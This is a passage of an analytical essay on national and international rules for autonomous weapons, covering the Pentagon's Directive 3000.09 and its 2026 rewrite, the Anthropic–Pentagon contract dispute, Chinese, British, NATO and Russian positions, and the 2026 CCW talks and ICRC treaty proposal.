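- The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator.
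- Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, see its status and switch its functions on and off.
- The people who authorize, direct or operate it must follow the law of war and their rules of engagement.

The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. It defines autonomous weapons by their ability to attack without further human intervention, and explains how such weapons can be approved. CNAS points out that the directive does not require a person in or on the loop during an attack, although some readers think it does. Officials can judge the weapon and a commander can judge the mission without anyone judging the particular target.

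The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that they had kept the standard flexible because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances. Zhu Rongsheng, Guangyu Qiao-Franco and Su Shi (2023), who studied states' arguments about human control for Tsinghua University, find the same reasoning in an American paper from April 2018, which cites missile defences such as Phalanx and Patriot as evidence that autonomy can improve an army's defences. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises the 2023 revision for not clearing up the ambiguity.

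Some flexibility makes sense, because a ship's crew with 20 seconds to stop a missile can't judge as carefully as an officer planning a strike on a parked truck. But it is hard to name a weapon that would clearly violate the standard. The standard also concerns what a weapon's design allows, so a weapon can meet it even if a hurried commander exercises very little judgment.

The directive also allows for some attacks on the wrong target. Under its glossary, minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. The hypothetical commander whose 40 munitions would hit about one civilian radar per mission could therefore comply, if senior officials found that rate acceptable and the attacks were lawful.

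### The senior review and its exemptions

In the United States, most autonomous weapons that attack need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. The reviewers check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they also require a legal review and proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

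The review requirement also covers modifications. If engineers update the software of a piloted drone so that the drone can hunt for targets by itself, it needs a review even though its hardware hasn't changed. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or intended environment change so much that the original approval no longer covers it.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

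- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

The exemptions for defensive weapons apply only if the targets are objects, so the Phalanx gun, which shoots down incoming missiles, qualifies. Autonomous weapons that attack people aren't exempt, but the directive doesn't prohibit them, whereas the International Committee of the Red Cross would. The directive doesn't cover mines, cyber weapons, or systems that aren't weapons, and the last group presumably includes planning software such as Maven.

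The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. A provision of the 2026 defence act, reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, now requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reasons for the waiver and say how long it should last.

Outsiders don't know how often the review has stopped a weapon. A spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet required it. Breaking Defense (2023) noted that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions or any that did had received a waiver. In September 2023 the Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on reviews of particular weapons.

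Just Security reads the directive as meaning that the United States does not currently authorize offensive, fully autonomous weapons. This reading goes further than the text, which requires permission for them. The Pentagon doesn't say whether anyone has received permission.

### The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command, but also for faster adoption. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, written after the order, dates the last update to January 2023. The deadline passed on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version.

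A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what would protect troops and allies if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced people's ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). He also credited the existing procedures with ensuring that weapons stay within set areas and that people can terminate their use (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2026).

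In September 2026 Hegseth gave the Pentagon another reason to move fast by announcing an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is meant to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is due to begin operating by October 2027. Its approved mission includes fielding "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange". Many of those drones may have pilots, so this mission does not commit the Pentagon to weapons that choose their own targets. But a command whose success depends on fielding drones quickly will have little reason to welcome a slow review.

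Specialists also disagree about what a rewrite of the directive should change. An article in Just Security proposes keeping the definitions but settling the hard cases. For example, a brigade launches a swarm at a formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search for the tanks one by one, the directive doesn't settle whether they are still attacking the "specific target group" that a person selected. It seems sensible to treat this as a new selection unless the drones can tell those tanks from others.

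*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes widening the definition of a weapon system to include the entire kill chain. The school strike in Minab is a good argument for doing so. If press reports are right, the mistake came from old images and a recommendation that nobody checked, and a review of the missile alone would have missed both. But if the definition includes every database and map, officials could find it little help in deciding which systems need the closest review.

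Brennan Deveraux of the US Army War College thinks the argument over definitions misses a larger gap. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, Deveraux (2026) observes that the directive covers the development of autonomous weapons at length but gives little guidance on when to use them. The monograph proposes certified staff, clear authority to launch, limits for each mission, and a database of mishaps like the one the military keeps for aviation. These would be improvements. At present a commander must use an approved weapon as its designers and testers intended, but the directive doesn't specify how recently someone must have looked at the search area.

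Deveraux also claims that people are always in control of autonomous weapons because they design them, give them missions and decide when and where to use them. This closely resembles the Chinese argument that people remain decisive because they make and direct the machines. It has the same weakness, since it would mean that people were in control of the 40 drones even as the drones dived at the war memorial.

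### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

In January 2026, the Pentagon adopted a policy of requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to set a stricter limit than the Pentagon's own. It refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what the Arms Control Association describes as "unprecedented coercive actions", including designating the company a supply-chain risk.

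Anthropic argued that current AI models were not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons. Pentagon officials objected to a supplier deciding which lawful missions the military could carry out. Both had a point. A company knows its model's weaknesses better than a customer does, but voters can't remove its executives, and a commander needs to know that the software won't stop working in the middle of a war.

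The Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing about more than the directive already covered. Because the directive is a policy rather than a statute, the Pentagon can rewrite it or waive the review. "Any lawful use" would include whatever a later version allowed, while Anthropic's contract would have kept its limit until both sides agreed to change it.

In the June memorandum, the White House took the Pentagon's side. It wants contracts to ensure that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system that the military depends on. It also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, with exceptions of up to a year.

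### China's definition by five features

China has published nothing comparable to Directive 3000.09. Its main public texts on autonomous weapons are papers its diplomats have submitted in Geneva. These papers propose what an international agreement should cover and do not give orders to Chinese commanders, so they are only partly comparable to the directive, which is an internal American policy.

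In a position paper of April 2018, China proposed that discussions should concentrate on fully autonomous lethal weapons, and gave them five features:

1. *Lethality.* The weapon carries enough explosive, or has other means, to kill.
2. *Autonomy.* No human intervenes or exercises control during the entire process of carrying out the task.
3. *Impossibility of termination.* Once the weapon has started, nobody can stop it.
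4. *Indiscriminate effect.* It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. *Evolution.* It learns by interacting with its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

If a weapon must meet all five criteria, as the list suggests, the definition is extremely narrow. The table applies the definition to five real weapons, including CAPTOR, an American sea mine from 1979 that listened for submarines and fired a torpedo at them. The Russian V2U drone can work without radio contact, according to Just Security.

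| Weapon | Lethal | No human part in the task | Nobody can stop it | Kills regardless of target | Learns beyond expectations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Simple pressure-plate mine | Yes | Yes, once laid | Yes, unless someone clears it | Yes | No |
| CAPTOR | Yes | Yes, once laid | Unclear | No | No |
| Harpy | Yes | Yes, after launch | Probably, after launch | No | No |
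| V2U | Yes | Reportedly | Yes, without radio contact | No | No evidence of it |

The definition catches none of them. The closest match is the pressure-plate mine, the crudest weapon in the table, because it really does kill regardless of who steps on it. Modern autonomous weapons escape largely because they are selective. The Turkish Kargu-2, which may have hunted retreating forces in Libya without a data link, would escape for the same reason. (Its manufacturer denies that it worked that way.)

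Almost no weapon would meet the requirement that it learn and exceed expectations. Armies normally test a version of the software and then use that version, and few commanders would want a weapon that acquired new abilities during battle. China could support a ban on weapons with all five features without giving up anything its military writers have proposed, including drones that search for and strike a type of target by themselves.

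This may be deliberate, but the text is not proof of China's motives. States often try to agree on the most alarming cases first. Such a ban would still do almost nothing about the weapons armies are using or developing now.

### Acceptable and unacceptable systems

In July 2022 China submitted another paper that divided autonomous weapons into two kinds. It proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" weapons, which have the same five features. "Acceptable" weapons can be highly autonomous but must always remain under human control. People must be able to use them safely and reliably and suspend them at any time. They must also comply with the principles of distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack.

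The Chinese paper's conditions for an acceptable weapon are stricter than the American rules in one respect. They require that humans be able to suspend the weapon, whereas the Pentagon can approve a munition that nobody supervises after launch. But a munition that nobody can suspend is classed as neither acceptable nor unacceptable if it attacks only certain targets or learns nothing on the way. The Harpy and the 40 drones fall into this gap, so the paper gives no rule for the weapons over which states most need one.

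China's other statements are more general. Zhu and colleagues report that in its December 2021 position paper on military AI, China called for accountability mechanisms and necessary training for operators. Catherine Thorbecke's "The AI arms race has a new front" (December 2026) quotes China's November 2026 account of talks between Xi Jinping and President Trump, in which China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Taken literally, that phrase covers far more weapons than the five features do, but the account included no definition of control.

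### Deciding wars and controlling weapons

The Chinese diplomatic papers concern human control, accountability and the laws of war, which are also the terms other governments use. They do not rely on the old military thesis that people, not weapons, decide wars. Chinese statements on AI often describe their approach as "people-centred" (以人为本), meaning that AI should serve people's interests. The phrase may resemble the military thesis, but it does not refer to the soldiers or masses who win wars.

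The difference has a practical reason. Mao's claim is about how China can win, so it would be an odd argument to make to possible enemies in a disarmament forum, and it doesn't justify a limit that binds all sides. The thesis appears mainly in PLA teaching and the PLA press, where writers use it to argue both for and against giving machines more autonomy.

A PLA officer who consults both kinds of text will read that people are decisive and that weapons should stay under human control. Neither principle settles whether the officer may send a drone beyond radio range to look for trucks. No other public source settles this either, though secret orders may.

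### Britain, NATO and Russia

Britain's 2022 defence AI policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can meet this requirement by supervising the attack or by setting limits beforehand. In practice the policy resembles the American standard, though Britain also rules out weapons that operate without such involvement. British doctrine from 2017 reserved "autonomous" for systems that can understand a commander's higher-level intent, which would exclude every weapon in the table above. According to an article in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, Australia's coalition partners use three different policy formulas, all based on the same law.

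NATO has principles for AI in general but no rule specific to weapons. Its defence ministers adopted a strategy in October 2021 that, according to Zhu and colleagues, calls for human judgment and accountability in how members develop and use AI. The principles also call for a way to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. Each member buys and commands its own weapons, so the detailed rules remain national.

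In a paper for the Geneva talks in July 2022, Russia defined a lethal autonomous weapon as a fully autonomous uncrewed device, other than a munition, that carries out missions without any involvement of an operator. The exclusion of munitions could matter a great deal, because a one-way attack drone such as the V2U destroys itself on impact and Russia could call it a munition. Russia accepts that people should control lethal autonomous weapons and suggests limits on targets, time and area, but it holds that existing law is sufficient and that each state should choose its own form of control. Puranen and Kukkola report that Russia's defence ministry also adopted a concept for the military use of AI in 2022.

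### One drone under five policies

Suppose a pilot is flying an armed one-way drone towards a road behind enemy lines when jamming cuts the link. The software takes over, searches five kilometres of road for up to ten minutes and dives at the first object it classifies as an armoured vehicle, without any person having seen that object.

| Policy | How it would treat the drone | What it would require |
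|---|---|---|
| United States | As an autonomous weapon | Both senior approvals or a waiver, realistic tests, and attacks within the intended time and area |
| China | As neither acceptable nor unacceptable | No clear rule, though an acceptable weapon would need a way for people to suspend it |
| United Kingdom | As permissible if human involvement suits the context | Limits set before launch, since nobody can supervise the attack |
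| NATO | As a use of AI, with no special category | Clear human responsibility, and a way to disengage the drone if it misbehaves |
| Russia | Possibly as a munition, outside the definition | Compliance with existing law, with controls that Russia chooses |

No government in the table has published a rule that a person must approve the attack on that particular vehicle. The American policy requires the most before launch. The drone does not qualify for the exemptions for defensive weapons, because it is attacking and nobody can supervise it. If it has not found a match within the ten minutes, it has to break off, because it can't get more input from the pilot.

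The American rules also leave open how to stop a malfunctioning drone once its link is cut. The Pentagon's principles for AI, which the Department of Defense repeats in the directive, require the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. Without the link, only the drone itself could do this, and a drone that misidentifies an ambulance as an armoured vehicle has no indication of the error.

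Small changes to the mission would alter the results. If the pilot had picked out one vehicle before losing the link, and the drone followed it, the Pentagon would consider the drone semi-autonomous and would not require a senior review. If the drone landed or disabled itself whenever it lost the link, a person could still decide on the target under all five policies, but the army could not complete the attack.

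### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China agree most clearly on human control of nuclear weapons. At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should maintain control over the decision to use them, and both governments included this point in their accounts of the meeting. The two presidents also spoke of developing military AI prudently and responsibly.

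The two leaders' statement is not a treaty and provides no means of verification. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it does not restrict drones with conventional warheads. AI could still process the warnings that a president sees, so automation bias could affect a decision that formally remains human. Neither government has much to gain from letting software start a nuclear war, which probably made this the easiest point to agree on.

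Trump and Xi returned to the subject of AI in 2026. After a summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions" (September 2026). The channel could be useful even without an agreement on autonomous weapons. If one side's drone attacked the other's ship by mistake, both governments would want to know quickly whether anyone had ordered the attack.

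The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's "US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI..." (November 2026), no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. (The administration now calls all AI "Super Intelligence", or SI.) China's account mentioned keeping AI under human control, but it was about AI in general.

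The two accounts don't contradict each other, and Bessent may have reported the conversation accurately. But without a written text, Chinese officials can deny that they made a military pledge, and American officials can interpret it as they like. The wording would be open to many interpretations even if both governments signed it. A commander who orders 40 drones to search a square of countryside is "involved" in a military decision made with AI, and so is an analyst who approves a target after a few seconds.

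## The attempt to write human control into international law

A treaty is harder to change than a government's own doctrine, such as the one President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite in June 2026. For more than a decade, supporters have sought a treaty on autonomous weapons in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Any one of the convention's 128 member states can block a decision.

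### How the CCW gives every state a veto

The CCW is a framework with few rules of its own about weapons. States have added five protocols to it, each covering particular weapons. A protocol binds only the states that accept it, and it takes effect six months after 20 states have accepted it.

States adopt protocols, expert reports and even meeting agendas by consensus. The chair asks whether anyone objects and, if nobody does, declares the text adopted. A state that dislikes a text but can accept it stays silent. A single objection blocks the text, even if the other 127 states want it.

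A state that opposes a new rule can therefore decline to join the protocol or block its adoption by everyone else. Declining is enough to keep its own forces free of the rule, but blocking also spares it the embarrassment of rejecting a rule that most of the world has accepted. Defenders of consensus usually argue that rules on weapons achieve little without the states that own most of the weapons, and that those states would leave a forum that could outvote them.

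The talks on autonomous weapons began with informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016. Member states then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the states endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. An attempt to go further failed at the review conference of December 2021. *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots* (Kahn, 2021) named the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel among the opponents. In November 2023 states asked the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, circulated a first draft in 2024 and revised it after each round of talks.

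Support for a treaty grew while the experts worked on this "rolling text". In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states that had taken that position by August 2026, 66 of them members of the CCW.

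### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. On the last evening, In den Bosch proposed "stopping the clock", a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past its deadline without officially doing so.

Aurel Sari, an international lawyer, quotes the report's definition in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Paragraph 25 defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as at least one weapon and other technology "operating together". Together, these must be able to identify, select and engage a target with fatal results, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

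Shortly before the adoption, In den Bosch explained how the group understood this wording. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, which is not an official record, he said that only a system's capability matters. The group had considered definitions based on purpose or primary function but had not adopted them. A manufacturer therefore can't escape the definition by calling an armed drone a reconnaissance aircraft.

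In den Bosch added that "capable" also applies to the manner of engagement. If so, a munition that could kill people counts even on a mission where it destroys only an unstaffed radar. The long dispute over the word "lethal" then matters much less. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* lists China, Russia, the United States, Ukraine and Israel among the states that insisted on keeping the word. They kept it, but on this reading it excludes few explosive weapons, because almost all of them can kill someone.

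The chair also explained the phrase "specific group of targets", which marks a boundary much like the Pentagon's. A weapon falls within the definition if personnel have named only a class of target and the weapon determines which objects to attack, but apparently not if they have picked out a particular formation for it to attack. The 40 drones sent after "self-propelled guns" are therefore autonomous weapons under both the Geneva and the Pentagon definitions.

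China joined the consensus even though the definition omits three of the five features China proposed in 2018: impossibility of termination, indiscriminate effect and evolution. The Harpy and the V2U both seem to fit the definition in paragraph 25. That does not make them illegal, because the definition only determines which weapons the other paragraphs apply to. France argued for a broad definition in 2025, and other delegations supported it for this reason.

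### Control, judgment and the missing paragraphs

In den Bosch presented the report to a preparatory meeting the following week. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he described a requirement of "control and human judgment", meant to ensure that attacks comply with the law of armed conflict. The report also specifies how people exercise that control and judgment. They must be able to understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. Other paragraphs cover testing and similar measures over a weapon's life, and responsibility for its use.

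The word order determines whether "human" applies to both "judgment" and "control". A year earlier the draft had called for "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). On 1 September 2026, Human Rights Watch urged the group in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) to link "human" to both nouns. The phrase In den Bosch used afterwards applies "human" only to "judgment". A government could argue that software keeping a drone inside a boundary supplies the "control". That would be a strained reading of a text about human responsibility, but the omission of "human" before "control" seems deliberate.

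The draft also said that only a human should be able to change a system's targets and mission parameters, and that people should be able to deactivate or neutralize it. Human Rights Watch wanted to keep these practical measures.

A statement Turkey made on the last day shows how little such language might require. Turkey understood paragraph 36(d) to permit autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had authorized beforehand. It also held that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct control in every phase of an attack. Turkey joined the consensus on the basis of this interpretation, which other states don't have to accept. Under it, the brigade commander satisfies the report by setting the square, the hour and the type of target, provided that the drones can't change them.

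Several stronger provisions disappeared from the drafts. Those of May and December 2025 would have limited autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, but that limit was gone by July 2026. On 3 September In den Bosch removed a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing, among other issues. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he told the delegates that some states rejected "shall" because it is treaty language, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. He therefore left the subject to future negotiations.

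On the same day he softened a provision about understanding the weapon. The earlier draft would have had states ensure that people understand it. The new one would have them ensure only that it can be understood, which a state could do by providing a manual without training operators.

Austria complained afterwards that "a few delegations" had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. The director of Stop Killer Robots, Nicole van Rooijen, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text, The Express Tribune (2026) reported. Both Austria and the campaigners still wanted to use the remaining text. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged that the report failed to reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

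### Sari's objection, tested on a changing network

Earlier drafts defined lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) more narrowly. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components. In den Bosch said that "operating together" conveys the same meaning and avoids a term that delegations understood differently.

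Sari doubts it, because functional integration suggested that a component counted only if the weapon needed it to work. A missile battery can use data from a military weather station but can fire without them, so the station was not part of the weapon. Components can "operate together" much more loosely. The definition also depends on what a system is *capable* of, so a sensor might count merely because it could contribute to an attack. Sari points out that states might then have to review such sensors as weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the laws of war, but does not call this breadth a flaw in itself.

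A hypothetical army connects six sensors, two computers that classify targets and three missile launchers in a network. Each sensor can work with either computer and any launcher, so there are 6 × 2 × 3 = 36 possible chains from sighting to launch. At dawn, a commander switches the network on and authorizes attacks on armoured vehicles in one valley.

At noon a drone spots a vehicle, and a computer classifies it and assigns it to a launcher. Four minutes later the enemy shoots the drone down, and a satellite takes over the tracking. When the launcher loses its connection, the software passes the target to a second launcher, which fires.

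Paragraph 25 clearly covers this attack, because weapons and components operated together and no person intervened after dawn. It is much less clear what made up the "system". The drone found the target but had crashed before the launch, and the first launcher never fired. A ground radar on the next hill was idle all day, but it could have replaced the satellite, so a literal reading of "capable" includes it too.

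The older wording has the opposite problem. No single sensor in this network is necessary, because the other five can replace it. A strict test of necessity would therefore exclude all six, leaving only launchers that cannot find targets and so no autonomous weapon. Drafters could fix this by asking whether the weapon needs *some* component of that kind, but simply returning to "functionally integrated" would not be enough.

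Legal reviewers would have a lot of work under either version. A seventh sensor would raise the number of chains from 36 to 42, and nobody will test each of them in rain, snow and smoke. Reviewers could more practically examine the rules by which components may join and test the least reliable chain those rules allow. Sari's objection therefore seems manageable for reviewers, but it is more serious for the commander, who has to understand a system without knowing at dawn which parts of it will carry out the attack.

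A clear advantage of the emphasis on capability is that a network counts as autonomous from the start if its software can carry on alone when an officer's link fails, even if the officer normally approves each target. But a network that always waits for an officer's approval falls outside the definition, even if the officer approves targets carelessly. If press reports are right, the definition would not have covered the strike on the school in Minab.

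### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The experts recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference endorse their elements and decide by consensus how to continue. The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda.

A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes what happened to the proposal over the following days. Magnus Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, a philanthropic group in Geneva, and plainly sympathizes with the treaty's supporters, but the account is unusually detailed.

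| When | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate | A legally binding protocol |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate", or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol", or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
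| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | An instrument |

In the last hours Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The second objection is a little odd, because the convention's full title begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons". Diplomats heard that the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow allowing it to agree to any negotiations, though some suspected this was a tactic.

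The 2026 mandate uses the words "elaborate" and "instrument", both of which have appeared in mandates that led to binding treaties. In 2019, on a Russian proposal, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the result was a binding treaty in 2024. In 2002, CCW members agreed to negotiate an "instrument" on unexploded munitions, which became a binding protocol a year later. But the cybercrime mandate specified a convention, and the 2002 mandate included the word "negotiate". The 2026 mandate does neither, and it no longer includes a commitment that the text will prohibit anything.

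The expert group will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to Jurist, a legal news service. States will also make that decision by consensus, so any of them could let the drafting proceed for two years and then object.

Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the result a significant step forward in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). This is defensible, since the experts had previously only been collecting elements and will now write an instrument. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, called the result an "empty agreement".

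### Who wanted what

The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions, Jurist reports. A Swiss news summary on Ziegler's page lists the United States among the opponents of a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The public record of the final night covers Russian objections in more detail than American ones, so it is hard to tell whether Washington would have blocked a protocol alone.

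Russia repeated its earlier position at the preparatory meeting in September, saying that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own form of human control. Russia, which can block any proposal in the CCW, also called discussion in other forums counterproductive.

China was more accommodating and much vaguer. It welcomed the experts' report, supported the continued development of rules within the convention, and hoped for a "mutually acceptable mandate", but did not commit itself for or against a binding protocol. Britain, which had opposed binding rules in 2021, likewise asked for a mandate that would build on the report and preserve the consensus. Turkey insisted that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

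Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the supporters of a protocol. During the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots published a count headed *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist makes the weaker claim that the same 98 were "supporting or open to" negotiating one. They would make up 77 per cent of the CCW's members if they all belonged to it, but the campaign's August count had included a few states that did not. Under majority voting, the supporters would very probably have had their mandate by Tuesday.

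### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has the most detailed plan for a treaty, which would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict the rest. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supplies wording that diplomats could copy into the draft.

One ban covers unpredictable weapons, whose effects in an attack people can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. The July 2026 draft already contained this ban, and the ICRC asked states to keep it. The ICRC regards it as an application of the existing rule against indiscriminate attacks, so it should be the easier ban for states to accept.

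The draft did not include the other ban, on weapons that target people. The ICRC would prohibit systems "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. Much of this wording comes from the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that banned such mines.

The ICRC gives several reasons. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians, the wounded, or soldiers trying to surrender. Police forces might also acquire them, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort, and armed groups could obtain or modify them.

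All remaining autonomous weapons would be allowed to attack only objects that are military by nature, including missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Other objects become lawful targets because of how they are used, and they can lose that status at any moment. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers before returning to passenger service. A drone using outdated information about the soldiers might hit the bus when it is carrying civilians again. The restriction would add to the limits on time, area and scale that the ICRC has recommended since 2021.

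These rules still allow many uses of autonomous weapons, including missile defence and munitions that hunt military radars in a suitable area. An army whose enemy fights on foot or from ordinary pickup trucks would need a person to choose the targets, whereas autonomous weapons could select enemy tanks. The ban on targeting people also protects infantry much better than tank crews, although crews can also try to surrender. Like the ban on anti-personnel mines, this distinction is easier to apply than to justify in every case.

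The ICRC still supports the anti-personnel ban in its plan. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), posted on its law blog on 3 December, argued for returning to that ban.

### Does existing law suffice?

Russia rejects new rules on the ground that existing ones are enough. The argument, in its most careful version, goes like this:

1. The laws of war apply to every weapon, including those that use AI.
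2. These laws already forbid indiscriminate attacks and excessive civilian harm, and they require precautions.
3. A weapon that cannot comply is therefore already illegal to use, while a weapon that can comply needs no ban.
4. New prohibitions would either repeat the law or outlaw weapons that might reduce civilian harm.

Hardly anyone disputes the first two points. In resolution 80/57 the UN General Assembly reaffirmed that nobody may use a weapon, autonomous or otherwise, that can't comply with the laws of war.

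Supporters of a treaty answer, correctly, that states did not design these laws for automated decisions about targets. This does little to show that a new treaty is needed, because general rules are useful for covering inventions that nobody foresaw, such as submarines, which medieval writers on the conduct of war did not have in mind.

Governments that agree existing law applies to autonomous weapons disagree about what it requires. Turkey isn't a party to Additional Protocol I, which sets out the duty of precaution in detail. When it joined the consensus in September, it declared that it did not accept the report's firmest wording as settled customary law, which would bind every state. Existing law therefore differs somewhat from state to state. Turkey's declaration is an example of the "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that Austria warned the preparatory meeting about.

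Additional Protocol I requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military one. A drone pilot who sees a school bus can turn away, but once 40 munitions have flown beyond radio range, no one can learn that a target is not military. One lawyer could conclude that the commander had no attack to cancel, and another that releasing weapons without a link was itself a failure to take precautions. A treaty could settle this by requiring a link, a short time limit or an empty search area.

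Opponents can reply that fixed limits become outdated. A ban on weapons that target people would forbid even a future machine that recognized surrender more reliably than a frightened soldier does. Russia already claims that autonomous weapons can reduce harm. This is plausible for some targets, but it is a reason to ask for evidence and to write the limits carefully and revise them, rather than to let each state set its own.

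Treaty supporters can cite as a precedent the 1995 ban by CCW members on laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. A general rule against unnecessary suffering already existed, but states evidently saw some value in a specific rule that soldiers and manufacturers could apply without a legal argument. The precedent is limited because armies had barely begun to field such lasers, whereas they have used automatic defences for decades and are now buying drones that need less and less supervision.

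Opponents are also right that new rules would not prevent every failure. According to the available accounts, the Minab strike involved old images, a weak check and a human decision. Existing law already required the attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, and better compliance with it would have helped the children more than a treaty on autonomous weapons.

Together, these arguments show that autonomous weapons are already subject to law. They give much weaker support to the claim that states need no common minimum standard for human control. Russia itself says that such control helps ensure compliance, and if each state defines it alone, a state's commitment to human control gives other states little assurance.

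### The General Assembly and a treaty outside the CCW

Løvold concludes that states that want rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. The General Assembly is the obvious alternative because it decides by vote and no state has a veto. In 2025, 156 states backed its resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). The resolution asked CCW members to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation".

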